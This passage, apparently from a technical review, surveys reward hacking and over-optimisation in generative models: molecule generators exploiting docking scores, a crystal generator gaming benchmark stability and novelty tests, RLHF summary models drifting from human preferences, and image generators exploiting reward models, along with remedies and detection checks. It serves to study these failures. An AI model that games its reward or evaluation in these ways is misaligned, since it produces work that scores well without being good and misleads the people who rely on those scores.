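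A simple fully connected network got unusually high docking scores, although it did worse than a transformer and a recurrent network on a separate set of design tasks. Its molecules contained long strings of carbon and nitrogen atoms, which the docking program scored far too highly. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that this network more easily exploits local patterns in the score, while transformers and recurrent networks tend towards solutions that involve the whole molecule.

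They then multiplied the docking score by two other estimates:

(−docking score / 20) × drug-likeness × (10 − difficulty of synthesis) / 9

More negative docking scores mean stronger predicted binding. Drug-likeness runs from 0 to 1 and difficulty from 1 to 10. A carbon–nitrogen string with a docking score of −16, a drug-likeness of 0.1 and a difficulty of 2 would score 0.07 overall. A more ordinary molecule with a docking score of −10, a drug-likeness of 0.8 and a difficulty of 3 would score 0.31, so the string would no longer rank above it.

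The new score was also harder to optimise. When limited to 25,000 different molecules, the generators barely improved on their reference models, though they improved considerably with ten times as many. In separate experiments, a KL penalty didn't help, which the researchers attribute to the generator learning to avoid invalid molecules anyway because they receive no reward. But those experiments didn't use docking, and a carbon–nitrogen string is a valid molecule, so we can't conclude from them whether a penalty would have prevented this exploit.

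### Checking one predictor with another

*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) distinguishes distribution learning, which aims to produce molecules that resemble an existing set, from goal-directed generation, which aims for particular properties. In the latter, the score often comes from a predictor trained on laboratory measurements. A split-data control can test whether the generator is exploiting that predictor.

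Suppose chemists have measured how strongly 2,000 molecules block an enzyme. They split the measurements at random into two halves and train predictor A on one half and predictor B on the other. They then train the generator on A's scores and use B to score its outputs. If A's scores climb while B's stay low, the generator may have found quirks that A picked up from its half of the data. A third predictor, trained on A's half from a different random start, helps show whether the quirks come from the data or from the training run.

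But regressional Goodhart would make the two predictors disagree somewhat even without a generator. If the true activity has twice the variance of each predictor's independent error, molecules picked from a catalogue because A scores them 3 units above average will average only 2 units above average on B.

A fair control therefore applies the same selection to real molecules held out from training. Only a larger gap for the generated molecules would point to exploitation. If the gaps are equal, the remedy is a better predictor. The control can also miss exploitation, because both predictors were trained on the same kinds of molecules and may misjudge an unusual one in the same way.

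### Docking scores and large language models

More recent work has applied docking scores to much larger models. In *MOLRGEN*, Formont, Darrin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model with 128 billion parameters to propose molecules for protein pockets. Each prompt asked for up to three properties, and the score was the geometric mean of the results, so a molecule that completely failed on one property scored 0.

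The test used proteins the model had not seen in training, with 16 attempts per prompt. The average score rose from 0.32 to 0.45, counting repeated and invalid molecules as 0, while the best score of the 16 rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. Most of the gain therefore came from producing fewer poor, invalid or repeated molecules, which is useful but less impressive than finding much better ones.

The molecules for each prompt also became more alike. The trained model still outperformed the original when the counted molecules had to differ slightly from one another, but not when they had to differ greatly. Formont and colleagues caution that docking is an imperfect predictor of binding, so these gains may not carry over to the laboratory. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a 2025 review, still lists reward hacking and reduced variety as risks of goal-directed generation.

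### Measuring the stability of a crystal

Crystals allow a more direct check, because a physical calculation can test the energies on which the score depends. A crystal is a small box of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction. Prakash and colleagues trained a generator called OMatG. It starts with atoms of undecided elements at random positions in a random cell. Over 63 steps, it moves the atoms, reshapes the cell and samples an element for each atom.

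Earlier reinforcement learning on generators of this type had either kept the elements fixed or changed them indirectly. Here GRPO acted directly on the probabilities of the elements, so training could change the chemistry of the outputs as well as their geometry. This also created more ways to exploit a faulty score.

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by forming something else. Take two elements, A and B, and set the energy of each in its pure form to zero. Suppose the only known compound, AB, has an energy of −0.4 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The atoms in a new crystal, A₃B, could instead form a mixture in which half of them make AB and the rest remain as pure A, with an average energy of −0.2 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.15 eV per atom, it lies 0.05 eV per atom above the mixture.

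The convex hull is the lowest energy that known phases (particular crystal structures of elements or compounds), alone or mixed, can reach at each composition. A₃B is therefore 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. A crystal on the hull is stable as far as anyone knows. One slightly above it is metastable, meaning it could lower its energy by changing into something else but may last a very long time, as diamond does.

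The answer depends on how well chemists have explored the combination of elements. If nobody had discovered AB, the same A₃B crystal would be compared only with the pure elements. It would lie 0.15 eV per atom below the hull and look like a major discovery.

### How a repacked metal counts as a discovery

Prakash and colleagues evaluated their generators on LeMat-GenBench, a community benchmark that counts how many of each method's 2,500 submitted structures are metastable, unique and novel. One structure that passed was magnesium with its atoms stacked in a face-centred cubic pattern instead of the usual hexagonal one. A chemist would hardly call this rearrangement a new material.

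| Test | What the benchmark requires | Why the repacked magnesium passes |
|---|---|---|
| Metastable | At most 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, according to at least two of three energy models | Its only competitors are known forms of magnesium, and its energy is close to theirs |
| Unique | No match among the other submitted structures | Other outputs have different elements or packings |
| Novel | No match among about 5.3 million known structures | None of them has magnesium in this packing |

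The same trick works for many metals and many packings, so a generator can submit hundreds of structures like this without proposing a new compound. Other evaluation methods share the problem. When the researchers ran the first 20 such packings through the evaluation code for MatterGen, another crystal generator, the code counted 16 as stable, unique and novel.

New forms of an element can be important. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, and a rule that excludes every single-element structure would exclude both. The benchmark correctly classifies the repacked magnesium as structurally different from the entries in its list. It fails only as a measure of what materials scientists hope to find, and excluding single elements relies on a judgement about what they hope to find.

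### Five scores and five exploits

The single-element structures were the last of five exploits. Each time, the generator learned to score well without producing better materials, and the researchers changed the scoring.

| What the score favoured | What the generator produced | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Little movement when the atoms relax to a lower energy | Structures that barely moved but had implausible energies | Score the energy |
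| Low energy relative to the pure elements | Strongly bound fluorides far above the hull | Score the distance to the hull |
| Energies as far below the hull as possible | Lithium–oxygen structures with falsely low energies | Give no extra reward below the hull |
| Closeness to the hull, plus a term for geometry | Oxygen and fluorine compounds with few known competitors | Ignore structures with fewer than 12 known phases near the hull |
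| Closeness to the hull, novelty and variety, ignoring thinly referenced hulls | Repacked single elements | Penalise single elements |

In the fluoride run, the share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing the metal ytterbium rose from 1% to 73%. The median energy relative to the pure elements reached a very low −2.31 eV per atom, but the median structure was still 1.08 eV per atom above the hull, more than ten times the limit for metastability, because its atoms could have formed other, more strongly bound compounds.

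A KL penalty didn't stop the later drift towards fluorine and oxygen. The share of structures containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59% without a penalty on the choice of elements, and from 12% to 60% with a coefficient of 0.005. Ignoring structures on hulls with few references worked much better, and the share fell from 12% to 7%. This comparison covers only one, fairly weak, penalty, but a coefficient ten times as large (0.05) also didn't prevent the drift towards single elements in another run.

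The correction for thin hulls led to the last exploit. When a structure had fewer than 12 known phases near its hull, the training program ignored its score and left it out of the group average. Single elements always fall below this limit. Ignoring these scores seemed reasonable because a claim of stability against so few competitors is unreliable but not necessarily false. But the generator was never penalized for producing the ignored structures, as it was for poor structures on well-referenced hulls. Prakash and colleagues blame the drift on this lack of a penalty.

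During that run, the share of outputs on hulls with few reference entries rose from 0.19 to 0.58, and almost all the growth came from single elements. Unlike with the other exploits, the score never rewarded the generator for producing single elements. It only failed to discourage them, and the benchmark then counted them as successes.

The reference model already produced a few single-element structures, so training might only have amplified an existing tendency. A second experiment, which started from a generator trained on a dataset about twenty times larger, makes this less likely. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from that generator, no single-element structures passed the three tests. After reinforcement learning with an earlier version of the score, 104 per 1,000 did.

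### What the guards changed

In its final form, the score for a structure was

−1 + c × (stability + novelty + 1) + 0.4 × variety

Stability is minus the energy above the hull, limited to between −1 and 0. Novelty ranges from 0 to 1 and also accounts for repetition. The factor c is normally 1, but it falls towards 0 when more than three of the 16 structures in a group share a composition. Variety compares the elements in the whole batch with those in the training data. Without this term, the generator came to use only a small range of elements.

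A single-element structure receives the worst stability value, −1. If it is novel, it scores 0 plus the variety term, while an equally novel compound on the hull scores 1 plus that term. Structures more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull also receive −1 for stability, because such values are more likely to be energy-model errors than discoveries.

The table compares the reference model with three versions of the training and with Chemeleon2, a crystal generator that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and is approximate.

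| | Counted by the benchmark, of 2,500 | Single elements | Compounds | Compounds on well-referenced hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 336 (13.4%) | 7 | 329 | 263 |
| No single-element guard | 939 (37.6%) | 502 | 437 | 344 |
| Penalty for every thinly referenced hull | 841 (33.6%) | 1 | 840 | 811 |
| Final guards | 1,138 (45.5%) | 4 | 1,134 | 871 |
| Chemeleon2 | 915 (36.6%) | 9 | 906 | 843 |

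Without the guard, the benchmark score nearly tripled, but 53.5% of the counted structures were single elements and the number of compounds rose by only a third. With the guard, single elements made up 0.4% of the counted structures and the number of compounds more than tripled. Closing the exploit gave a higher benchmark score as well as better outputs, perhaps because training no longer went toward metals.

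The final version looks less exceptional in the last column. It leads Chemeleon2 by 223 structures overall but by only about 28 on well-referenced hulls. It also beats the version that penalised every thinly referenced hull by 297 structures, but about four-fifths of that lead comes from thinly referenced hulls. Some of these structures may be real discoveries. Prakash and colleagues call them candidates and recommend that benchmarks report how many known phases support each claim.

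The training score also resembles the benchmark. Both reward novelty and uniqueness, and one of the benchmark's three energy models supplied the energies for training. To see how much this overlap mattered, the researchers trained a version without the novelty term. It reached 39.3%, so about 80% of the improvement over the reference model doesn't depend on rewarding novelty or uniqueness directly. The benchmark's novelty test is also harder than the one in training because it compares structures with a much larger set, but the overlap in energy models remains.

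The researchers also swapped the scores used for OMatG and Chemeleon2. Their score raised Chemeleon2's result from 36.6% to 43.7%. With Chemeleon2's score, OMatG reached only 18.6%, and 4.1% of the counted structures were single elements. Chemeleon2 rarely produces these because the fixed network that translates its internal representation into atoms seldom outputs them. A loophole in a score can therefore stay hidden until someone uses the score with a generator that can exploit it. Each swap was a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

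### Whether selection or better geometry could explain the gain

A simpler way to get stable crystals is to sample many from the reference model and keep those with the best stability scores. The researchers drew 47,795 structures, about as many as a training run uses, and submitted the top 2,500. Only 7.7% of these were metastable, unique and novel, a smaller share than in an ordinary sample. Most were rediscoveries, and only 11.5% of the valid structures were novel.

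This shows that selecting for stability alone favours known materials, but not that selection in general can't match reinforcement learning. At the reference model's rate of 13.4%, around 6,400 of the 47,795 structures would pass all three tests, or somewhat fewer if many are duplicates. A filter that also checked novelty could perhaps have filled most of the 2,500 places. The version trained without the novelty term is the fairer comparison, and its 39.3% is still far above 7.7%. A trained generator also keeps its higher yield, while selection has to discard most of every new sample.

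The other control trained only the positions and the cell, leaving the choice of elements as it was. It scored 9.8%, below the reference model's 13.4%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from choosing better combinations of elements. The comparison is imperfect because this run used only the stability part of the score, but terms that reward a variety of elements would have had little effect when the choice of elements wasn't being trained.

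### A check from quantum mechanics

All these energies come from neural networks, and a generator could learn to produce structures for which the networks are wrong. The researchers therefore recalculated the energies of a sample with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method that calculates a material's energy from its electron distribution. They did not use this much slower method for any of the scores.

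On well-referenced hulls, the network and the slower method agreed for 63 of 67 structures on whether the energy was within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. Their energies differed by 0.016 eV per atom on average. Only 22 of the structures came from the final generator. The methods agreed on 20 of those, but with such a small sample, the true rate of agreement for that generator's structures could plausibly be as low as 70%. One agreement was also mostly luck, because the network put a compound of cobalt and holmium at 0.101 eV per atom, just over the limit, and the slower method put it at 0.283.

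The check is good evidence that the final generator wasn't mainly exploiting errors in the energy model, but it can't detect the other problems. The sample included seven single-element structures, and the two methods agreed on six of them. The network correctly placed a repacked 12-atom cell of copper close to the hull (0.007 eV per atom above it, compared with 0.003 from the slower calculation), but the structure was still just copper.

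Hulls with few reference phases have a similar limitation. The methods agreed on 19 of 21 structures for these hulls, including the single elements. But both methods' hulls come from the same collection of known phases, so a competing compound missing from one is missing from both. Settling such a case would require working out which compounds could compete and calculating their energies too.

### What did not improve

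The share of outputs that passed the benchmark's basic structural checks fell from 94.1% to 69.8%. The 45.5% figure already accounts for this drop because it is a share of all 2,500 structures, but users still have to discard many more broken outputs.

Training didn't increase the number of fully stable structures that were also unique and novel either. The reference model produced 8 and the trained model 7, compared with 36 for Chemeleon2. Selecting from the reference model's 47,795 structures gave 72, the highest count, even though that method did worst on the main measure.

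The scoring formula probably explains this. A structure at the limit of metastability scores only 0.1 lower than one on the hull, while novelty is worth up to 1. The score therefore strongly rewards structures that are new and fairly stable, but adds little for reaching the hull.

The chemistry also changed in a way the main measure doesn't capture. The average energy relative to the pure elements rose from −0.733 to −0.055 eV per atom, so the typical output became barely more stable than its separate elements. The researchers recalculated 22 structures from the final generator on well-referenced hulls. Of these, 19 contain only metals, and six of those 19 contain only rare-earth metals. Rare-earth metals are chemically very similar, so swapping one for another often gives a new composition with little change in energy.

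One of the 22 is a cell with 19 potassium atoms and one mercury atom. The slower calculation confirmed that it is close to the hull, and the guard against single-element structures doesn't apply because it contains two elements. It may look to a materials scientist much like repacked potassium with an impurity. The published figures give the number of elements in each structure but not their proportions, so they don't show how common such cells are.

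## Experiments on images and text scored by learned models

Researchers can check whether a crystal's energy is low with a slow enough calculation, but no calculation can tell them whether a summary or a picture is good. Instead, they usually ask people to compare outputs and then train a network, called a reward model, to predict those people's choices. The predictions serve as the proxy score and, like other learned scores, are least reliable on outputs unlike the training examples.

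### How a reward model learns

Suppose a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and prefers one of them. Training adjusts the reward model r to reduce

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in score into a predicted probability that people will choose the higher-scoring output. This probability is 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 3.

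This formula includes only the outputs that somebody compared. A trait that merely accompanied quality in those outputs, such as length, can therefore earn a high score by itself. Wang and colleagues call these traits "survivor features", which remain after training has reduced many criteria to one number. Their other examples include deferential formatting and high-contrast artefacts in images.

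### Summaries that people stopped preferring

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers trained reward models on paid labellers' comparisons of summaries, then used PPO with a KL penalty to raise the language models' reward scores. With moderate optimisation, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the ones in the dataset 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned from examples.

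To test how far they could optimise against the reward model, the researchers trained a series of generators on an earlier version of it, each with a different KL coefficient. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Direct tests of the reward models found specific flaws, including difficulty recognising improvements that shortened a summary. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and the researchers checked whether the scores rose. When an edit lengthened the summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time, the same rate at which other people preferred it. When an edit shortened the summary, the rate was only about 65%, compared with 76% for people.

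Another test used posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised the smaller reward model's score about 66% of the time and the larger model's score about 25% of the time. The larger model was better on average, but it scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

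The larger reward model agreed with labellers on about 70% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on examples. On summaries from the generator trained by reinforcement learning, agreement fell to 62%. Labellers also agreed with each other less often on those summaries (60%, down from about 70%), so most of the drop could be because the summaries were harder to tell apart, rather than because the reward model was less accurate on text unlike its training data.

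Another measure, a summary's probability under the larger model trained on examples, did stop predicting which summary labellers would prefer. Before reinforcement learning, they preferred the more probable, and so more typical, summary in 54% to 62% of comparisons. Among the reinforcement-learned generator's summaries, they preferred it in 47%.

The human judgements used to train a reward model can also be poor. In an earlier project, labellers rated a model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly bad. For the new project, the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their agreement. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Even people who had discussed what makes a good summary disagreed on about a quarter of pairs of summaries, and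 readers of stories or poems would probably disagree more. A reward model trained on such choices learns a mix of different people's tastes.

### Curves for the rise and fall of quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, to get enough ratings to measure over-optimisation precisely. This gold-standard model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimised a generator against each one. They could then get the gold-standard score of any answer with little effort.

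They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference model has a simple formula:

log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

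best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. It then predicted new measurements up to n = 60,000 well, which is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to data already collected.

The formulas also imply how much a badly timed stop would cost. The answer is the same for any positive α and β, as long as the curves hold:

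| KL divergence, relative to the best stopping point | Share of the best gain, best-of-n | Share of the best gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak, so someone who stops at half or double the ideal divergence keeps most of the benefit.

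Larger reward models had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every size, which makes the effect easy to calculate. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the best gain is 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4 nats. Reducing β to 0.4 raises the best gain to 1.79 and moves it to 20 nats. A modest improvement in the reward model's robustness can therefore allow much more optimisation.

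More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't improve it at all.

The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger one started out better and gained less from optimisation. The researchers compared only two sizes, and they warn that more capable models might manipulate a reward model in ways that theirs could not.

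In the best-of-n experiments, the generator isn't trained, and the program only chooses among answers written by the reference model. The gold score can still fall, because the reward model scores a few of the thousands of ordinary samples far too high. Reinforcement learning can take a generator much further from the data. One of the over-optimised summary generators from 2020 had a KL divergence of 250, which would take about 10¹⁰⁹ samples per post to reach by best-of-n sampling.

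The main weakness of this design is that the gold measure is itself a reward model. It belongs to the same family of networks as the proxies, so it may share their errors, and an answer that exploits a shared error would count as a real improvement. The measured decline could therefore be smaller than the one people would notice. The 2020 summaries are a useful complement because people judged them, although there were far fewer measurements.

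### Later tests of the curves

Some newer methods train the generator directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality also rises and then falls under these methods, and that the reinforcement learning curve still fits. It used GPT-4's choices between answers as the gold measure. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the general shape more than the exact formula. Correcting the training objective for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

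The 2022 experiments left the effect of data unclear, since α and β didn't change with the number of comparisons in any simple way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at the best gold score a reward model can deliver, and how this depends on the number of comparisons M. In a simplified model where output quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s, they prove that the average gain can't exceed

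s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain is limited by the distance moved or the information in the comparisons, whichever is smaller. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support about 5.3 nats of useful divergence and a million support about 9.9, so 100 times as much data allows less than twice as much optimisation.

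They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and one in log M explained 99.0%. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Statistical tests favoured √log M over log M for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise, but could not distinguish between the two fits for the smallest.

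Whether the best gold score follows log M or √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, hardly matters within the tested range but matters a lot beyond it. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raised the score by some amount. Raising it by the same amount again would take 150 million comparisons if it follows log M, and about 1.2 billion if it follows √log M. Either way, more comparisons of the same kind soon stop being worth collecting.

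Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing samples that approximates the best generator under a KL penalty. They did not train a generator or collect human judgments, and they name both as next steps.

### Training a diffusion model from a score

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by removing noise added to real ones. It then turns noise into a new picture in steps, each guided by a text prompt. In *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning is difficult here because the score arrives only when the picture is finished, so it is hard to tell which steps raised or lowered it.

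A policy gradient also needs the probability of each output, which is impractical to compute for a whole diffusion image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate action. At each step the network predicts an average and the sampler adds a known amount of random noise, so the step's probability is easy to calculate. The paper's method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), adds up the changes that would make each step more probable and multiplies the total by the finished picture's score, so every step in a high-scoring picture becomes more probable, whether or not it contributed to the score.

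One score was a predictor of aesthetic quality, trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. Two others were based on the picture's size as a JPEG file, one rewarding smaller files and the other larger ones. Training on the aesthetic score turned the pictures into drawings. Minimising file size smoothed the pictures, and maximising it filled them with noise.

The noise fits the entropy argument, since random pixels compress worst. The drawings are harder to classify. People did like such pictures, since the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks, but the generator applied the style to prompts that had previously produced natural-looking images. A drawing is an ordinary kind of picture but can be an unusual response to a particular prompt, and a user who wanted a photograph would consider it a failure.

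A similar change of style can occur because the generator never produces anything better to learn from. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *DiffExp*, trained Stable Diffusion with DDPO on the single prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", using ImageReward, a reward model that rates how well a picture matches its prompt. None of the sampled pictures contained a bicycle, so there were no examples of one for reinforcement learning to reward. Training changed the style of the dolphin pictures but did not make them match the prompt any better.

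To address this, they made the samples more varied by weakening the prompt's influence during the early denoising steps, restoring it later, and randomly emphasising individual words such as "bike". In their main experiments, this method reached the same score with about 20% fewer samples. Some apparent exploitation of the score may therefore result from a lack of good alternatives to learn from.

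### Checking one image score with another

To test whether their gains were real, Chae and colleagues trained generators on either the aesthetic predictor or another reward model, PickScore, and then rated the pictures with ImageReward, which was not used in training. Generators trained with the more varied samples got higher ImageReward scores than those trained without them. The researchers conclude that quality had improved and the generators were not just exploiting the training score.

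That conclusion depends on ImageReward having different weaknesses from the score used in training. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give some reason for doubt. They gave reward models a picture with a right and a wrong caption, and recorded how often the right one scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. The far-right column shows how often each model predicted which of two pictures people preferred.

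| | Added object or attribute | Position of objects | Counting | People's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 81.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 61.6% |
| ImageReward | 96.1% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 65.1% |
| HPSv3 | 79.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 66.8% |
| HPSv3's base model, before preference training | 98.3% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 56.6% |

ImageReward is good at detecting when a picture lacks something its caption mentions, such as a bicycle. But neither ImageReward nor PickScore can reliably distinguish a dolphin on a bicycle from a dolphin under one. A generator trained on PickScore could therefore get such relations wrong without lowering either score.

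HPSv3, a newer reward model, started as a general model for images and text that did well on all three visual tests. Training on over a million preference pairs made it better at predicting people's choices but worse on all three tests. Su and colleagues attribute the decline to the form of the data. The two pictures in a typical pair have the same prompt but differ in style, flaws and content, so a network can often pick the preferred one from style alone.

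The caption test may exaggerate the problem. Preference training only compares pictures for the same prompt. If a reward model added 5 points to every picture for one caption and nothing for another, its training loss would not change, because the extra points cancel within each pair. They don't cancel when the test scores one picture with two captions, so a reward model could fail the test and still rank pictures for a given prompt correctly. The test matters in practice only if reward models that do better on it also train better generators.

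### Narrower without leaving the data

Generators can also lose variety while their pictures remain realistic. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* describes this as a known weakness of reinforcement learning on diffusion models. It adds a reward for variety when training LlamaGen, a different type of generator that produces an image as a sequence of tokens.

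The variety reward compares the average and spread of image features in generated pictures with those in real ones. It then asks how much worse the match would be without a given picture:

reward = mismatch without the picture − mismatch with it

Suppose half of all real photographs are outdoor pictures, and a batch contains three indoor pictures and one outdoor picture. If indoor is coded as 0 and outdoor as 1, the squared errors in the mean and standard deviation add up to a mismatch of 0.07. Without the outdoor picture the mismatch would be 0.50, so its reward is 0.43. Without one of the indoor pictures it would be 0.03, so the reward for each of those is −0.04. The actual method applies the same principle to many features and uses a running average over batches.

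Training also rewarded pictures for matching the prompt, as measured by a network called CLIP, and for scoring well on a predictor of human preference. The researchers then measured precision and recall, which they had not rewarded directly. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the generator's range.

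| Generator | Prompt agreement (rewarded) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.226 → 0.235 | 0.74 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.54 |
| Large | 0.235 → 0.236 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
| Extra large | 0.235 → 0.237 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.67 → 0.67 |

The small generator gained most on the rewarded score and was the only one to lose recall. Even with a reward for variety, its pictures became more realistic but covered less of the range of real pictures, which is the opposite of drifting out of distribution. The two larger generators kept their recall, but their scores barely moved, so it isn't clear whether their size prevented a loss or they had simply changed less. Precision and recall also overlap with the variety reward, because all three compare generated pictures with the same kind of real ones. They could fail to detect that pictures have become less interesting if the pictures are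 still realistic and varied.

### How much the remedies help

Stopping early is the easiest remedy, and the flat peaks of the fitted curves suggest that the timing doesn't have to be exact. It still requires some gold measurements, because the proxy score keeps rising after quality has started to fall. A KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that changing the penalty changed where a run ended up on the curve, but at any given divergence the gold score was about the same with or without it. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. The chess generator benefited more from its KL penalty because the penalty also counteracted an entropy bonus.

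Changing the reward model's training data can raise the peak itself. Su and colleagues mixed ordinary preference data with pairs that match one picture with a right and a wrong caption, so the model can't use the picture's style to choose between them. The resulting reward model did better on the visual tests and predicted preferences at least about as well as existing ones. Reinforcement learning with it improved generators by an average of 5.5% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, attributes and relations, but not whether people find them interesting. The reward model outperformed HPSv3, which had learned from six times as many preference pairs. These results suggest that the weakness on captions was more than an artefact of the test, and that adding new kinds of comparison can help more than adding more of the old kind.

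Retraining the reward model on the generator's new outputs addresses the cause most directly, since it adds the unfamiliar outputs to the training data. According to the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, splitting a run into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, should add β × d × log k to the gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a run with a single reward model has lost its entire gain by d = 7.4. Four stages covering the same distance would gain 5.1, nearly four times the maximum gain with one reward model at any distance.

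That calculated figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as accurate near the changed generator as the original was near the reference model, and that no limit is reached as quality improves. The 2020 summary project retrained its models repeatedly, but each round also added comparisons, so its success could be due as much to having more data as to having newer data. Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

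An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and uses their average or lowest score, so a generator has to exploit all of them to score well. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies that found this helpful, one of which has the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" in its title. The table of caption tests suggests one reason ensembles don't eliminate it. Averaging PickScore and ImageReward might cancel some of their separate errors, but both are close to guessing on the position of objects, so neither can do much to correct the other there.

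## Automatic checks that reveal the failure

A program can check thousands of outputs in minutes, so developers can run automatic checks after every update, which they can't do with human ratings. No automatic check catches every failure, and most stop being useful once the generator trains on them.

### Entropy and KL curves

Tracking entropy and KL divergence takes almost no extra compute because training already calculates the probabilities they need. Entropy falling towards zero is a reliable sign of collapse. An unusual rise suggests drift. In the chess runs, for example, entropy passed 1.0 per token and the boards filled with pieces.

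KL divergence measures drift more directly, but it stays small when the failure is rare. If one strange kind of output grows from 0.001% to 1% of the total and nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.06 nats. The change is easier to see in individual outputs, where the logarithm of P(x)/π₀(x) is about 6.9 for each strange one and close to 0 for the rest.

Reward and entropy curves don't measure quality. Both were stable in the chess run where Feng and colleagues found the same tactic behind different-looking boards. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty also acts directly on these curves, so they can look healthy while the outputs get worse.

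### Why likelihood can mislead

Another check is to calculate each output's probability under the reference model, also called its likelihood, and treat low values as a sign of drift. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, an image generator that can calculate any picture's probability density, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

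The model needed an average of 3.464 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.389 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture, which makes the density of a house-number picture roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. The same thing happened with two other types of generator, including PixelCNN, which produces a picture one value at a time, much as the chess transformer produces a board. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 pictures lower likelihoods than house numbers.

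The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates pictures that look like house numbers, even though it gives them higher likelihoods. A biased coin shows how this is possible. If it lands heads 90% of the time, 100 flips have these probabilities:

| Tails in 100 flips | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.003% |
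| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13% |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵³ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | almost 0 |

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it comes up only once in about 38,000 attempts. About 94% of attempts give between 5 and 15 tails, because there are so many of those sequences. A likelihood threshold would correctly reject a sequence with 50 tails but accept all heads as the most normal result.

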